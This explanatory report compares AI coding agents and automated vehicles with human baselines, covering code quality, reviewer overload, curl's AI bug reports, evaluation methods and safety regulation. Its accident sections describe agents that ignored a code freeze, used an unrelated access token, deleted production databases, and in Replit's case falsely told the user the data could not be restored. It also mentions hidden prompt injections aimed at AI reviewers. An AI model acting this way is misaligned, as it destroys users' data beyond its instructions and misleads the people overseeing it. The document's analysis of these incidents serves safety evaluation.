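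| Measure | Estimated effect of adopting Cursor |
|---|---|
| Number of saved changes per month | +3% (could be chance) |
| Lines of code added per month | +29% |
| Warnings from an automatic code checker | +30% |
| Duplicated code | +7% (could be chance) |
| Code complexity | +42% |

Projects added three to five times as many lines in their first month with Cursor, but the gain had disappeared after two months, while the extra warnings and complexity (a score for how hard the code is to follow) remained. He et al. estimate that complexity would have to triple to cancel the speed gained from Cursor, so it explains only part of the slowdown. Some developers probably stopped using the tool.

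When the researchers accounted for the size of each project's code, Cursor had no separate effect on warnings. Most of the increase came from having more code, with about as many warnings per line as before. A per-line comparison would therefore have shown almost no change in warnings, even though there were many more to deal with. Complexity, however, was still about 9% higher than the amount of code could explain.

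Some warnings are false alarms rather than defects. Half of the projects had three contributors or fewer, so the results may not apply to companies with professional reviewers. The settings file shows only that somebody tried Cursor, and projects in the comparison group may have used other AI tools.

The results for more autonomous agents are similar. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) estimated that adopting agents raised warnings by about 18% and complexity by 39%. Output rose substantially only in projects that hadn't visibly used AI before. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) found that quality fell most in projects with the least developed practices for using AI, so part of the problem may be avoidable.

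### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence on 2026 agents comes from a medium-sized software firm whose technology chief asked its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the firm's developers until April 2026, by which time the firm had nearly reached the target. Unlike developers in the Cursor projects, they kept producing more as they gained experience with the tools.

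Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. Automated reviewers soon covered more of them than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet developers didn't reverse or repair a larger share of changes after merging them.

That is reassuring about the quality of each change, but the same failure rate on twice as many changes means twice as many failures. Whether users are worse off depends on what the extra changes did. Many were new features and bug fixes, and if nobody had written those fixes, the bugs would have remained.

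The pressure on reviewers extends well beyond this firm. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites a GitHub report that agents were opening over 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026. It also cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring developers' work. From the periods when the developers' organisations used AI least to those when they used it most, the median time in review rose more than fivefold, and merges without any review rose 31%. Faros has a commercial interest in the problem, and factors other than AI use may also have changed between those periods.

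There is less evidence that AI-written changes have caused major outages. In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site failed several times in a week, and one failure stopped customers from checking out for six hours. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, internal documents mentioned a "trend of incidents" linked to AI-assisted changes. Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools, and that the cause was an engineer acting on inaccurate information rather than faulty AI-written code. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying "the cause was unrelated to AI".

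The dispute is partly about what counts as an AI failure, a question that also arises when an agent deletes data or exceeds its instructions. Even if Amazon had blamed AI for every outage, outsiders couldn't conclude that AI-assisted changes were riskier than human ones, because they don't know how many changes of each kind Amazon made.

### Reports that maintainers can't ignore

Open-source software often depends on a few *maintainers*, who fix reported faults and decide which changes to accept. Other people's agents can give maintainers extra work even if the maintainers use no AI. In the opening formula, this extra work is part of *E*, the effect on people outside the deployment.

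The best-documented case is curl, a program that transfers data over the internet and runs on phones, cars and televisions. In September 2025, its seven-person security team received three or four reports of possible security flaws a week. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) reports that just assessing one could take hours to several days. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, had long complained about AI-written reports. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) shows one that describes a nonexistent function and a crash that never happened.

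Curl paid a bounty for genuine security flaws, which gave people a reason to submit guesses. According to LWN, before the project ended the payments, it asked submitters to declare their use of AI, but they soon stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts, and public shaming worked only to some extent. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* reports that the project received seven submissions within 16 hours in January 2026, bringing the year's total to 20. Curl announced the end of the bounty that month and closed the programme on February 1.

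The reports later improved. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg writes that almost all reports since March had used AI, but bad ones had stopped being a problem. About 15% to 16% identified a real security flaw, at least as high a share as before AI, and many of the others identified ordinary bugs. The models had improved and there was no longer a reward for guessing, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed.

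Better reports didn't reduce the workload, because there were many more of them. Stenberg (2026) writes in *The pressure* that by May curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg's weekly email of May 18, 2026 mentions 18 in a single day, as many as the project used to get in two months. In October, about ten a day arrived for several days. An accurate report also takes longer to deal with than an invented one, because somebody has to understand the flaw, judge how serious it is and arrange a fix. In June, Stenberg apologised for not merging more of the ordinary changes people had proposed (email of June 5, 2026).

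On October 26, curl began handling security flaws of low and medium severity in public, so that more people could help. Stenberg (2026) concedes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users get the fix. Overloaded maintainers are passing some risk on to curl's users. The decision may still be right, because flaws that wait in a private queue for months are dangerous too.

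In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 suspected security flaws at once. The maintainers' verdicts appear in Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Real security flaw | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 findings, 41 identified a real problem, a high rate for any reviewer. But most were bugs that no user had reported, and 11 of the problems were still unfixed two weeks later. One finding was completely wrong, and its recommended change would have created the flaw it described.

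Curl's users are probably safer because of AI reports. Attackers can run similar tools, so unreported flaws don't stay hidden for long. Stenberg wrote in an email on November 14, 2026 that Anthropic had recently found a high-severity flaw in curl. As of May, the most recent one dated from October 2023. But a handful of people do the extra work for a benefit spread across billions of devices, and measuring the reports' accuracy doesn't show that imbalance. Stenberg (2026) argues in *ignore the slop* that maintainers can't in good conscience ignore real flaws just because AI found them.

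Proposed changes cause similar problems. DataFusion, an open-source data-processing project, had about 300 open pull requests in summer 2026 and 500 by mid-October. One account opened 12 in under three hours, according to *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026). Writing a pull request used to take effort, so it showed that the contributor cared about the project. Lamb felt that such people deserved a careful review, but couldn't keep this up when a short prompt could produce just as much to read. Maintainers of large projects now consider burnout their main concern, according to a Linux Foundation survey covered in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026).

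*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that the number of pull requests maintainers flagged as low-quality AI work peaked in May 2026. Contributors had disclosed using AI in only 14% of them. The later decline may mean that AI contributions improved, as curl's reports did, or that tired maintainers stopped flagging bad ones. Some projects now limit how many pull requests a person can have open at once. Curl lowered its limit to two, whether or not the contributor uses AI (Stenberg, email, October 24, 2026).

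### A fixed number of reviewers

Better code can lead to more defects in the finished software. Suppose a team reviews 1,000 changes a month, and 100 of them contain a defect. Reviewers catch 80 of these, and the other 20 end up in the software.

The team then adopts coding agents, which halve the defect rate to 5% but produce five times as many changes. The same reviewers now have to check 5,000 changes containing 250 defects, with a fifth of the time for each change. The number of defects that get past review depends on the share the reviewers can still catch.

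| Share of defects that review catches | Defects that escape per month |
|---|---|
| 92% | 20 |
| 80% | 50 |
| 50% | 125 |
| 28% | about 180 |
| 16% | 210 |

Even if reviewers caught the same share of defects as before, 50 would escape. To keep that number at 20, they would have to catch 92% of defects, a larger share than before, in a fifth of the time.

The bottom row assumes that the catch rate falls in proportion to review time. It also describes a team that carefully reviews a random fifth of the changes and approves the rest unread. The 28% row accounts for reviewers finding the obvious defects first. It assumes that each fifth of the old review time catches the same share of the remaining defects, so the first fifth catches about 28% and all five catch 80%. In that case, about 3.6% of merged changes would contain an escaped defect, up from 2%, even though the agents' defect rate is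 half the humans'.

Reviewers can catch more defects by choosing which changes to read. If they can identify a fifth of the changes that contains 60% of the defects, and review it as carefully as before, they miss 130 defects. Even if that fifth contained every defect, they would still miss 50.

The team could also accept fewer changes. With 1,000 AI-written changes a month and the old amount of review time, 10 defects would escape, half as many as before. In the toy example at the start, an AI that is twice as safe breaks even when it does twice as many tasks. That holds here only if review quality stays the same. Under the assumption behind the 28% row, escaped defects return to 20 when the number of changes rises by only a third, because each extra change leaves less time to review the others.

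At the company that doubled its output, the failure rate stayed flat even though each reviewer's load doubled, so the example may overstate the harm from busier reviewers. Automated review may have made up for some of the lost human attention, or some defects may still be undiscovered.

### Letting AI do the reviewing

Review capacity needn't be fixed, because AI can review code too, and curl already uses AI reviewers. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites 2024 work in which models trained to criticise code caught more bugs than unaided people did. The models also reported some bugs that didn't exist, though people working with the models made fewer of these errors than the models alone.

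An AI can even find faults in its own work. *Broken by Default* (2026) describes a test in which models reviewed 89 pieces of their own code, all provably containing security flaws, and recognised 70 as unsafe. But the test included no safe code, so a model that called everything unsafe would have got a perfect score, and the results don't show how often the models would raise false alarms.

In the invented example, suppose an AI reviewer catches 80% of the 250 defects. That leaves 50, and if the hurried humans catch 28% of those, 36 escape. A second AI reviewer that also catches 80% on its own would catch 40 of the remaining 50 if it failed independently of the first. Only about 7 defects would then escape, but there would still be 36 if both AI reviewers missed exactly the same defects. To bring the total down to 20, the second has to catch about 45% of what the first missed. The humans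 may also catch less than 28% of what remains, since hurried readers mostly find obvious mistakes, which the AI has probably caught already.

AI reviewers from the same family of models are unlikely to fail independently. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that such models share training data and methods, so adding another may hardly reduce the number of missed defects. Models from different companies can also share weaknesses. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites a study of multiple-choice tests in which, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

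Another AI review can still be useful. In the same paper's tests, the findings from repeated reviews by one model overlapped by only about 52%, so another pass often reported something new. But the overlap only measures agreement between reports, some of which may be false. It doesn't show how many defects all the reviews missed. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) proposes planting known defects in realistic changes and testing whether a mix of models misses fewer of them.

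Some mistakes are hard to find even for a reviewer who reads code well. Suppose a shop asks for a 10% discount on orders over £100, and the agent applies it to each item over £100. The code may run without errors and match its own description. An AI reviewer given only the code can't detect the mistake, and one that is also given the request may misread it in the same way. A test based on the request and written independently of the code would expose the mistake if it included an order of several cheap items totalling more than £100.

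The agent can also supply evidence that is easier to check than its reasoning. AI-written reports to curl now often include a small program that triggers the flaw, which maintainers can run instead of trusting hundreds of lines of explanation. But the program only shows that the flaw exists, and maintainers still have to decide whether it matters. Lamb sees many AI-written changes that are correct but solve a problem nobody has, and running the code won't reveal that.

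## Agents with access to accounts and systems

Agents with a user's passwords and permissions can send emails, issue refunds, spend money or delete files, often before anybody checks. A pull request, by contrast, changes nothing until somebody merges it. Some of what these agents do is ordinary office work, so it makes sense to compare them with employees. But a company can also run many copies of an agent day and night on jobs it would never pay a person to do.

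To save money, a company might have an agent search its online storage every night and delete files nobody needs. The agent would need permission to delete almost anything. Its instructions probably wouldn't list which files matter, because a sensible employee would know or ask. No employee has ever done this job, so there is no human record to compare the agent with. Researchers would have to create one by giving people similar tasks.

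### How researchers make a human baseline

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes how the research organisation METR measured how long software tasks take people, so that it could express an AI model's ability as the length of the tasks the model completes half the time. METR recruited professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They worked in the same computer environment as the AI while METR recorded their screens, and most weren't allowed AI tools on the longer tasks. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. The study drew on more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours.

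Pay affected the results because people could often earn more by guessing, or by giving up and moving on to a task that suited them better. Some attempts therefore failed for reasons unrelated to skill, so Kwa and colleagues calculated task times from successful attempts only. Scored the same way as AI models, the professionals completed half of the tasks that take about 90 minutes, although METR paid them for up to eight hours. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, completed half of the tasks that take 110 minutes. The researchers thought the human figure was artificially low, but a company could have advertised the comparison as showing that o3 beat human professionals.

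Comparisons between agents and humans also depend on which humans are chosen. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff to fix problems in one of its programs, in one case 81 minutes rather than 5. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the staff's times would. So an agent can match a skilled outsider and still lack what a long-standing employee knows, such as which of two similarly named databases holds the live customer records. That knowledge prevents accidents, but METR designed its tasks to need little of it.

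*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to publish most of these details, including how many people took part, what qualifications and resources they had, and how the developer recruited them. A developer without a human baseline has to explain why one wouldn't be appropriate or feasible. Agent developers could usefully follow the same rules.

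For very long jobs, a baseline may be too expensive to collect. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system for about $900. *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks are effectively impossible for work on this scale, and that independent researchers should carefully document individual runs instead. Such records can show what agents can do, but one successful run can't show how often they would cause damage.

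### What success on a test leaves out

Most agent tests count successes, so an agent that saves a file in the wrong format gets the same score as one that deletes the whole project. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that very few of their tasks heavily penalize a single mistake, partly because including more such tasks would make human baselines more expensive.

A test of this size would probably miss rare accidents. METR ran each model about eight times on each of 170 tasks, for roughly 1,360 runs. If an agent destroyed something important once in 10,000 runs, the test would have a 13% chance of including at least one such accident. If people did so equally often, the chance of seeing it in 800 human attempts would be 8%. The test therefore couldn't show whether the agent or the people had more accidents.

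In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure how severe violations are separately from how often they occur. They tested 15 models on general assistant tasks and on simulated customer service for an airline. In the customer service tasks, an AI judge looked for violations such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check, and rated each as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1). Newer models broke the rules less often, and serious violations were rare. To calculate the safety score, they multiply the violation rate by the average severity and subtract the result from 1. They leave this score out of their overall reliability figure because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%.

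But the safety score is itself an average, so an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a major violation in 1% of them. The researchers report frequency and severity separately, which reveals the difference, but their scale still treats the worst violation as only four times as bad as the mildest. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes agent failures as heavy-tailed, meaning most are harmless and a few are catastrophic, and recommends also testing how well a system recovers.

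### An employee and an agent with the same error rate

Suppose an employee and an agent each start one wrong deletion in every 10,000 jobs. The agent runs in several copies around the clock, asks for confirmation less often, deletes faster, and works through a part of the system that has fewer ways to undo a mistake. (All the numbers are invented.)

| | Employee | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs per year | 2,000 | 100,000 |
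| Wrong deletions started per year | 0.2 | 10 |
| Share avoided by asking first | 50% | 10% |
| Wrong deletions carried out per year | 0.1 | 9 |
| Records deleted before anyone notices | 200 | 10,000 |
| Share that nobody can recover | 10% | 30% |
| Records permanently lost per year | 2 | 27,000 |

A comparison of error rates would show no difference between the agent and the employee, but the agent loses 13,500 times as many records because it does 50 times as many jobs and loses 270 times as many records per job on average. Even if it took over only the employee's 2,000 jobs, it would lose 540 records a year instead of 2.

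The table also shows that making deletions easier to undo would help more than having the agent ask as often as the employee does. If the agent asked that often, it would still lose 15,000 records a year. If the company made deletions easy enough to undo that only 1% of deleted records were unrecoverable, the agent would lose 900 a year.

Having the agent ask permission before every deletion also has drawbacks. If one job in 20 involves a deletion, someone has to answer 5,000 questions a year, only 10 of which concern a mistake. A person who has correctly approved 499 deletions is likely to approve the next one without checking it.

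Yearly averages may also be misleading, because copies of one agent can all make the same mistake at the same time, much as robotaxis stalled together during a power cut.

### The Replit accident

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing a Replit agent that builds apps from plain-English instructions. Fortune (2025) reports that he had ordered a freeze on all changes. According to SaaStr, his instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters, but the agent kept changing code. After some database queries came back empty, it ran commands that deleted live records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

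Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable. The company separated development databases from live ones, improved its recovery tools and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to Replit's documentation, a published app now gets its own production database.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had panicked. That is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything, and this one had also given false information about recovery. A better explanation for the extent of the damage is that the preview and development versions of SaaStr's app shared a single database, which SaaStr hadn't realised.

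Engineers also run commands on the wrong database, though most would probably have asked first if they had been told eleven times to change nothing. SaaStr should also have checked its setup. But SaaStr was trying to build software without a developer, so a developer's error rate is the right baseline only if it would otherwise have hired one. If it would have built nothing, there would have been no app and no agent with access to its data.

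### The PocketOS accident

In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, was using Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. According to its founder, quoted in the AI Incident Database, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when a login credential didn't match. The agent found an unrelated access token, which works like a password for programs, and used it to tell the cloud provider Railway to delete a storage volume that held PocketOS's live database.

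Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, reports that the backups also seemed to be lost. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, and rental businesses couldn't see their customer records or bookings. Two days after the accident, the founder confirmed that the data had been recovered.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account for Railway, explains why a single command could do so much. The token gave access to everything in the account, because Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the narrower options obvious. Someone who deleted the volume on Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but a program's request took effect at once. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay for requests from programs.

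A person and an agent can make the same mistake in the same system with different consequences because they use different interfaces. Companies put confirmation screens and undo buttons in the interfaces people use. Agents often use interfaces meant for scripts, which may lack these safeguards because a script normally does exactly what an engineer wrote.

The deletion took nine seconds, but an engineer's command would have run just as fast. An engineer would probably have spent longer beforehand checking what was on the volume or asking a colleague. Abdelwahab also argues that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going. This somewhat overstates how reliably people stop, and Railway has a reason to emphasise the agent's behaviour over its own missing safeguard.

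The data survived in both accidents, but it doesn't always. In October 2026, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of an entire season of a Swedish reality competition (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* adds that the agent had access to the production server and that the show couldn't air. Agents can also act so quickly that people have little time to intervene. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covers an allegation that Anthropic's Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds.

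### "Any developer tool"

Amazon has explicitly made the comparison with human mistakes. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* relays a Financial Times report in which anonymous employees blamed a 13-hour outage in December 2025 on Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, which had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. Amazon disputes this. It says that one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions was briefly interrupted, and blames an employee's badly configured access settings, "the same issue that could occur with any developer tool". It has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

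Amazon is probably right that a person with the same access could have caused the same interruption, but that doesn't show that people would do so as often. Suppose 50 engineers have had more access than they need for ten years without an accident. Their record may be good mainly because they never use most of that access. An agent that tries whatever might solve its problem could use the access they never touched in its first week, so their record is a poor guide to how safe the same permissions are for an agent.

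A fair comparison between engineers and agents doing similar jobs would count each group's destructive mistakes per thousand hours of access to live systems, including mistakes that were later reversed. None of the companies involved in these accidents seems to have published such figures. News reports can't replace them, because journalists are more likely to cover a database deletion when an AI caused it than when an engineer did.

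Undo periods, separate test databases and narrow permissions would prevent many accidents, whether caused by staff or by agents. They matter more as agents do more of the work, so a company that relied on its engineers' caution may need them for the first time.

### What a reasonable person would have understood

*Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (Schneier and Raghavan, July 2026) proposes measuring the gap between what a user asks for and what an AI does. The coefficient's name is a pun on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, and refers to genies that grant wishes in ways the wisher regrets.

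The measure covers two kinds of failure. An agent may misread the request, for example by buying a coffee plantation when someone wants a cup of coffee. Or it may achieve the right goal by unacceptable means, such as breaking into an airline's booking system to get a seat on a full flight. Ordinary errors, such as fetching the wrong quarter's figures, don't count. PocketOS's agent failed in the second way, since nobody had asked it to delete anything.

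To measure this, testers would put the agent in a sealed copy of a real system, with real tools and tempting shortcuts. Some tasks would be impossible to do honestly. People would judge whether the agent did what a reasonable person would have understood the request to mean. Schneier and Raghavan want testers to weight each failure by the harm it would cause and to score agents on their worst behaviour rather than their best. They would also test the same model with different amounts of freedom, since the surrounding software determines what it can do. The score has to be reported with a measure of useful work, because an agent could otherwise get a perfect score by refusing every task or asking endless questions.

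This approach works better than a human baseline for new tasks, because people can judge what a request meant even if nobody has done the job before. A test of the storage agent could include a folder called "old" that holds the only copies of this year's contracts. A test based on the PocketOS accident could leave a powerful token where the agent can find it during a routine repair.

A good score wouldn't show that an agent is safer than a human. People also misread requests and cut corners, so testers would have to give some people the same tasks. Judges will sometimes disagree about what is reasonable, such as whether a year-old draft is rubbish. The measure also focuses on the person giving the instructions, so an agent that sends an open-source project 50 accurate bug reports, exactly as its user asked, could score perfectly while overwhelming the maintainers.

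Schneier and Raghavan think that when an AI violates the reasonable meaning of an instruction, the misbehaviour is the AI's, not the user's. One reader replied that people who choose an unreliable tool are responsible for what it does. The reasonable-meaning test could be useful whoever is right, since a company liable for its agent's mistakes has more reason to find them beforehand.

### When nobody knows the right answer

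Many office decisions can't be checked against a known correct answer. If a government rejects a bid for a contract, nobody finds out how well that bidder would have done the work. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), short for "marginal risk assessment", offers a method for such cases. Evaluators subtract the risk of the process the AI would replace from the AI's own risk, separately for matters such as reliability, fairness, security and cost, instead of trying to measure the AI's true error rate.

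Since evaluators can't check the answers, they use three substitutes:

- **Predictability** is whether a system gives the same result when they repeat or reword the input.
- **Capability** covers benchmark scores, speed and agreement with human reviewers.
- **Interaction dominance** is how well each system does in contests against the other, such as trying to change its opponent's stated beliefs.

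One system beats another only if it is at least as good on every chosen measure and better on at least one.

Chen and colleagues tried the first two on an organisation that assesses written applications. Two people score each application from 1 to 5, and a third steps in if their weighted scores differ by more than a set amount, such as one point. Chen and colleagues asked whether an AI could replace one of the two. Both the AI and the human reviewers scored consistently, but at different levels. The AI generally agreed with a person less than two people agreed with each other, and it may have favoured large vendors. It saved time, but applicants might be able to manipulate it with instructions hidden in their documents. Because using the AI improved some measures and worsened others, neither arrangement is better than the other under MARIA's own rule.

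These substitutes can find differences that deserve investigation, but they can't show which system is right. A reviewer can be consistent and still undervalue small firms every time. A persuasive system may win the contests with bad arguments. Capability is ambiguous even within the method, since Chen and colleagues treat it as a sign of both effectiveness and greater potential for harm.

The method is much less useful when the AI replaces nothing, because there are no human reviewers for it to agree with and no opponent for the contests. Chen and colleagues do allow "no system" as a baseline, and evaluators could still run the storage agent ten times on copies of the same folder to see whether it deletes the same files each time. But their case study also assumes that the existing process carries a tolerable risk and that the AI brings no new kind of risk that overwhelms the safeguards.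 For the storage agent, the first assumption means that leaving old files alone is tolerable, which is often true. The second assumes away the main danger of letting software delete almost anything.

For new tasks, the net harm is *N*(*a* − *c*), the harm the agent causes minus the harm of leaving the job undone. In an invented example, hackers steal customer data from old files twice a year, at a cost of £10,000 each time. The agent prevents both thefts but deletes five files a year that somebody needed, at £500 each, so it saves £17,500 a year. If it also destroys the live database once every ten years, at a cost of £1 million, that adds an average of £100,000 a year and turns the saving into a net loss of £82,500 a year. Ten test runs on a folder would probably look the same with or without the risk of that accident.

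## What laws and safety standards compare with

Most laws and safety standards for new technology compare it with a person or an older system doing the same job, so they leave out new tasks and changed behaviour. A few rules count these effects, most explicitly American tobacco law.

### Rules for automated vehicles

In 2017, an ethics commission set up by Germany's transport ministry published rules for automated driving. Koopman and Widen quote one that allows licensing only if the technology is expected to bring "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". This requirement became known as *positive risk balance*. Under another rule, risks that technology can't yet remove are acceptable as long as the balance is positive. German carmakers in particular have since used positive risk balance as their main test of acceptable safety.

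The commission's wording could apply to harm on the roads as a whole. Cars that halved the crash rate but tripled the amount of driving could then fail, as in the toy example at the start. Engineers tend to read the rule more narrowly. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) defines it as requiring an automated vehicle to carry less risk than a state-of-the-art vehicle with a human driver. The same cars would pass under that definition.

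The binding rules are closer to the narrow version. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep themselves in lane while a driver stays ready to take over, and EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers cars that need no driver within set conditions. Both require the absence of "unreasonable risk". According to Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, both define unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". This baseline is stricter than the average driver and resembles the modelled attentive drivers that Waymo uses, but it still compares one vehicle with another.

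Regulation 157 also forbids the system from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Traffic data can show which situations are foreseeable, but deciding which collisions a competent driver would prevent is harder. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe a proposal in which expert assessors rate people's driving, but researchers have tried it only for keeping a safe distance on motorways.

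The two researchers also explain how to estimate a car's overall risk. For each situation, engineers multiply how often it arises by the chance of a crash and the severity of the injuries, then add up the results. The researchers call the first number exposure, but it measures how often a situation arises during ordinary driving, such as how many cars cut in per hour, and doesn't include how many hours people drive. The total is therefore a rate, and it stays the same if cheap rides double the traffic.

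In 2025, a UN working party was developing a more general method for approving automated vehicles. It combines simulation, test tracks, trials on public roads, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring after approval. The monitoring is meant to detect unexpected behaviour by the vehicle. It could also reveal that pedestrians or other drivers behave differently around the cars, but it includes no comparison with the same roads without automated vehicles.

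Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closer to counting all the effects of automated vehicles on road safety. It requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and at making road safety in Great Britain better than it would be without them. The second aim could cover extra trips and changes in other people's behaviour. But harm from extra driving would show up only if the government measures total casualties rather than casualties per mile. Any one company's small fleet would also have too small an effect to show up in national figures.

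The United States doesn't approve cars before they go on sale. Its road-safety regulator can order a recall if it finds an unreasonable risk, and Koopman and Widen list the level of exposure among the factors that determine whether a risk is unreasonable. In practice, the regulator applies this test to particular defects, such as the software that made Waymo's cars pass school buses. The regulator would have to depart sharply from this approach to ban a vehicle because of its overall crash rate, let alone because it had attracted passengers from trains.

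### Older engineering rules

Safety engineers had general rules for acceptable risk long before automated cars. One, from French public transport, is called GAMAB, for *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("at least as good overall"). Under this rule, a new signalling system, for example, must not be more dangerous than the one it replaces. Because the rule compares overall risk, designers can accept a slightly higher risk of one kind of accident if they reduce another by more.

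GAMAB works well when the new system does the same job as the old one. It can miss both benefits and harms when the number of passengers changes. If better signalling allows more trains and people take them instead of driving, they travel much more safely, but a comparison of the two signalling systems leaves out that benefit. When a system does something new, GAMAB has no older system to compare it with.

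Another rule, *minimum endogenous mortality* (MEM), comes from European railway engineering and caps the risk from a system instead of comparing it with another. It starts with the natural death rate at the age when people are least likely to die, roughly 5 to 15. That rate is about 2 in 10,000 a year. A single technical system may add at most a twentieth of that, or 1 death per 100,000 people a year. The fraction is small because a person may depend on many such systems at once.

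Because MEM limits risk per person per year, the safety it requires per mile depends on how far people travel. Koopman and Widen cite a rate of about one American road death per 74 million miles. In a country with 10,000 miles of driving per resident each year, close to the American figure, that rate gives 13.5 deaths per 100,000 people. Automated cars that did all the driving would have to be about 14 times as safe per mile to stay under MEM's limit. If cheap rides doubled the distance, they would have to be 27 times as safe.

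But MEM does not account for the risk of whatever the system replaces. Cars five times as safe as human drivers would exceed its ceiling even if they took over all existing driving and prevented four-fifths of road deaths. This makes a rule that is already strict for new trips far too strict for trips that replace human driving.

British safety law requires companies to make risks *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). They must keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than the harm it prevents. This test doesn't depend on how well a human does the same job, so a company whose cars are already safer than human drivers must still make cheap safety fixes.

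ALARP also becomes more demanding as a fleet grows. Suppose a safety measure costs £5 million a year and prevents one death per billion miles, and that preventing a death is worth £2 million. For a fleet that drives 100 million miles a year, the measure prevents a tenth of a death a year, worth £200,000, so the company can refuse it. At 5 billion miles a year, it prevents five deaths, worth £10 million, so the company has to adopt it. Under ALARP, extra trips are therefore a reason to make each trip safer, but the rule doesn't help decide whether those extra trips are worth their remaining risk.

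### Koopman and Widen's wider test

Koopman and Widen consider positive risk balance necessary but not sufficient. They would add limits on risk transfer and negligent driving, compliance with the industry's own safety standards, control of each specific unreasonable risk, and attention to ethics and fairness. Ethics and fairness include not letting companies blame a test driver for a badly run test programme.

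Koopman and Widen also want the comparison to use human drivers whose cars have the same safety equipment. Otherwise, good brakes can make up for poor computer driving in the results. Suppose ordinary cars have 100 deaths over a given distance, and people driving new cars with automatic emergency braking have 80. If a computer drives the same new cars and has 90, the company can truthfully advertise 10% fewer deaths than in ordinary cars, even though switching the computer on makes the new cars more dangerous. Koopman and Widen call this a *risk subsidy*. They cite an analysis by Noah Goodall in which early users of one driving feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than off.

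The right baseline depends on what the buyer would otherwise have done. If they would have driven the new car themselves, the baseline is 80. If they would have kept an old car, it is 100, and the purchase does make the roads safer, though a new car without the computer would do so even more.

Limits on risk transfer protect people whose risk rises even as total harm falls. Koopman and Widen imagine road deaths falling by half, but with everyone still harmed being a child getting on or off a school bus. A 2020 report for the European Commission recommended that no category of road user face more risk than before. A regulator that measured this risk per pedestrian per year would also count some of the harm from new trips.

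The same reasoning applies over time. If a company deploys an immature system because the lessons will save lives later, today's road users bear a risk for the benefit of future ones.

A good average safety record doesn't excuse negligence. A person who runs a red light and kills someone is at fault no matter how many years they have driven safely. Koopman and Widen write that saving lives doesn't earn anyone a "coupon for one free homicide". They would hold a computer driver to the same standard and make its manufacturer responsible.

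Koopman and Widen would also stop companies from leaving out crashes that were mostly someone else's fault. If a robotaxi brakes for no visible reason and drivers keep hitting it from behind, the law may blame those drivers every time, even though they might not have crashed without the robotaxi. Koopman and Widen want both the rate of crashes a vehicle causes and the rate of all crashes it is involved in to be below the human rate. The second rate includes crashes where nearby drivers react to the robotaxi and hit it, but not crashes it provokes between other cars. None of their criteria deals directly with extra driving.

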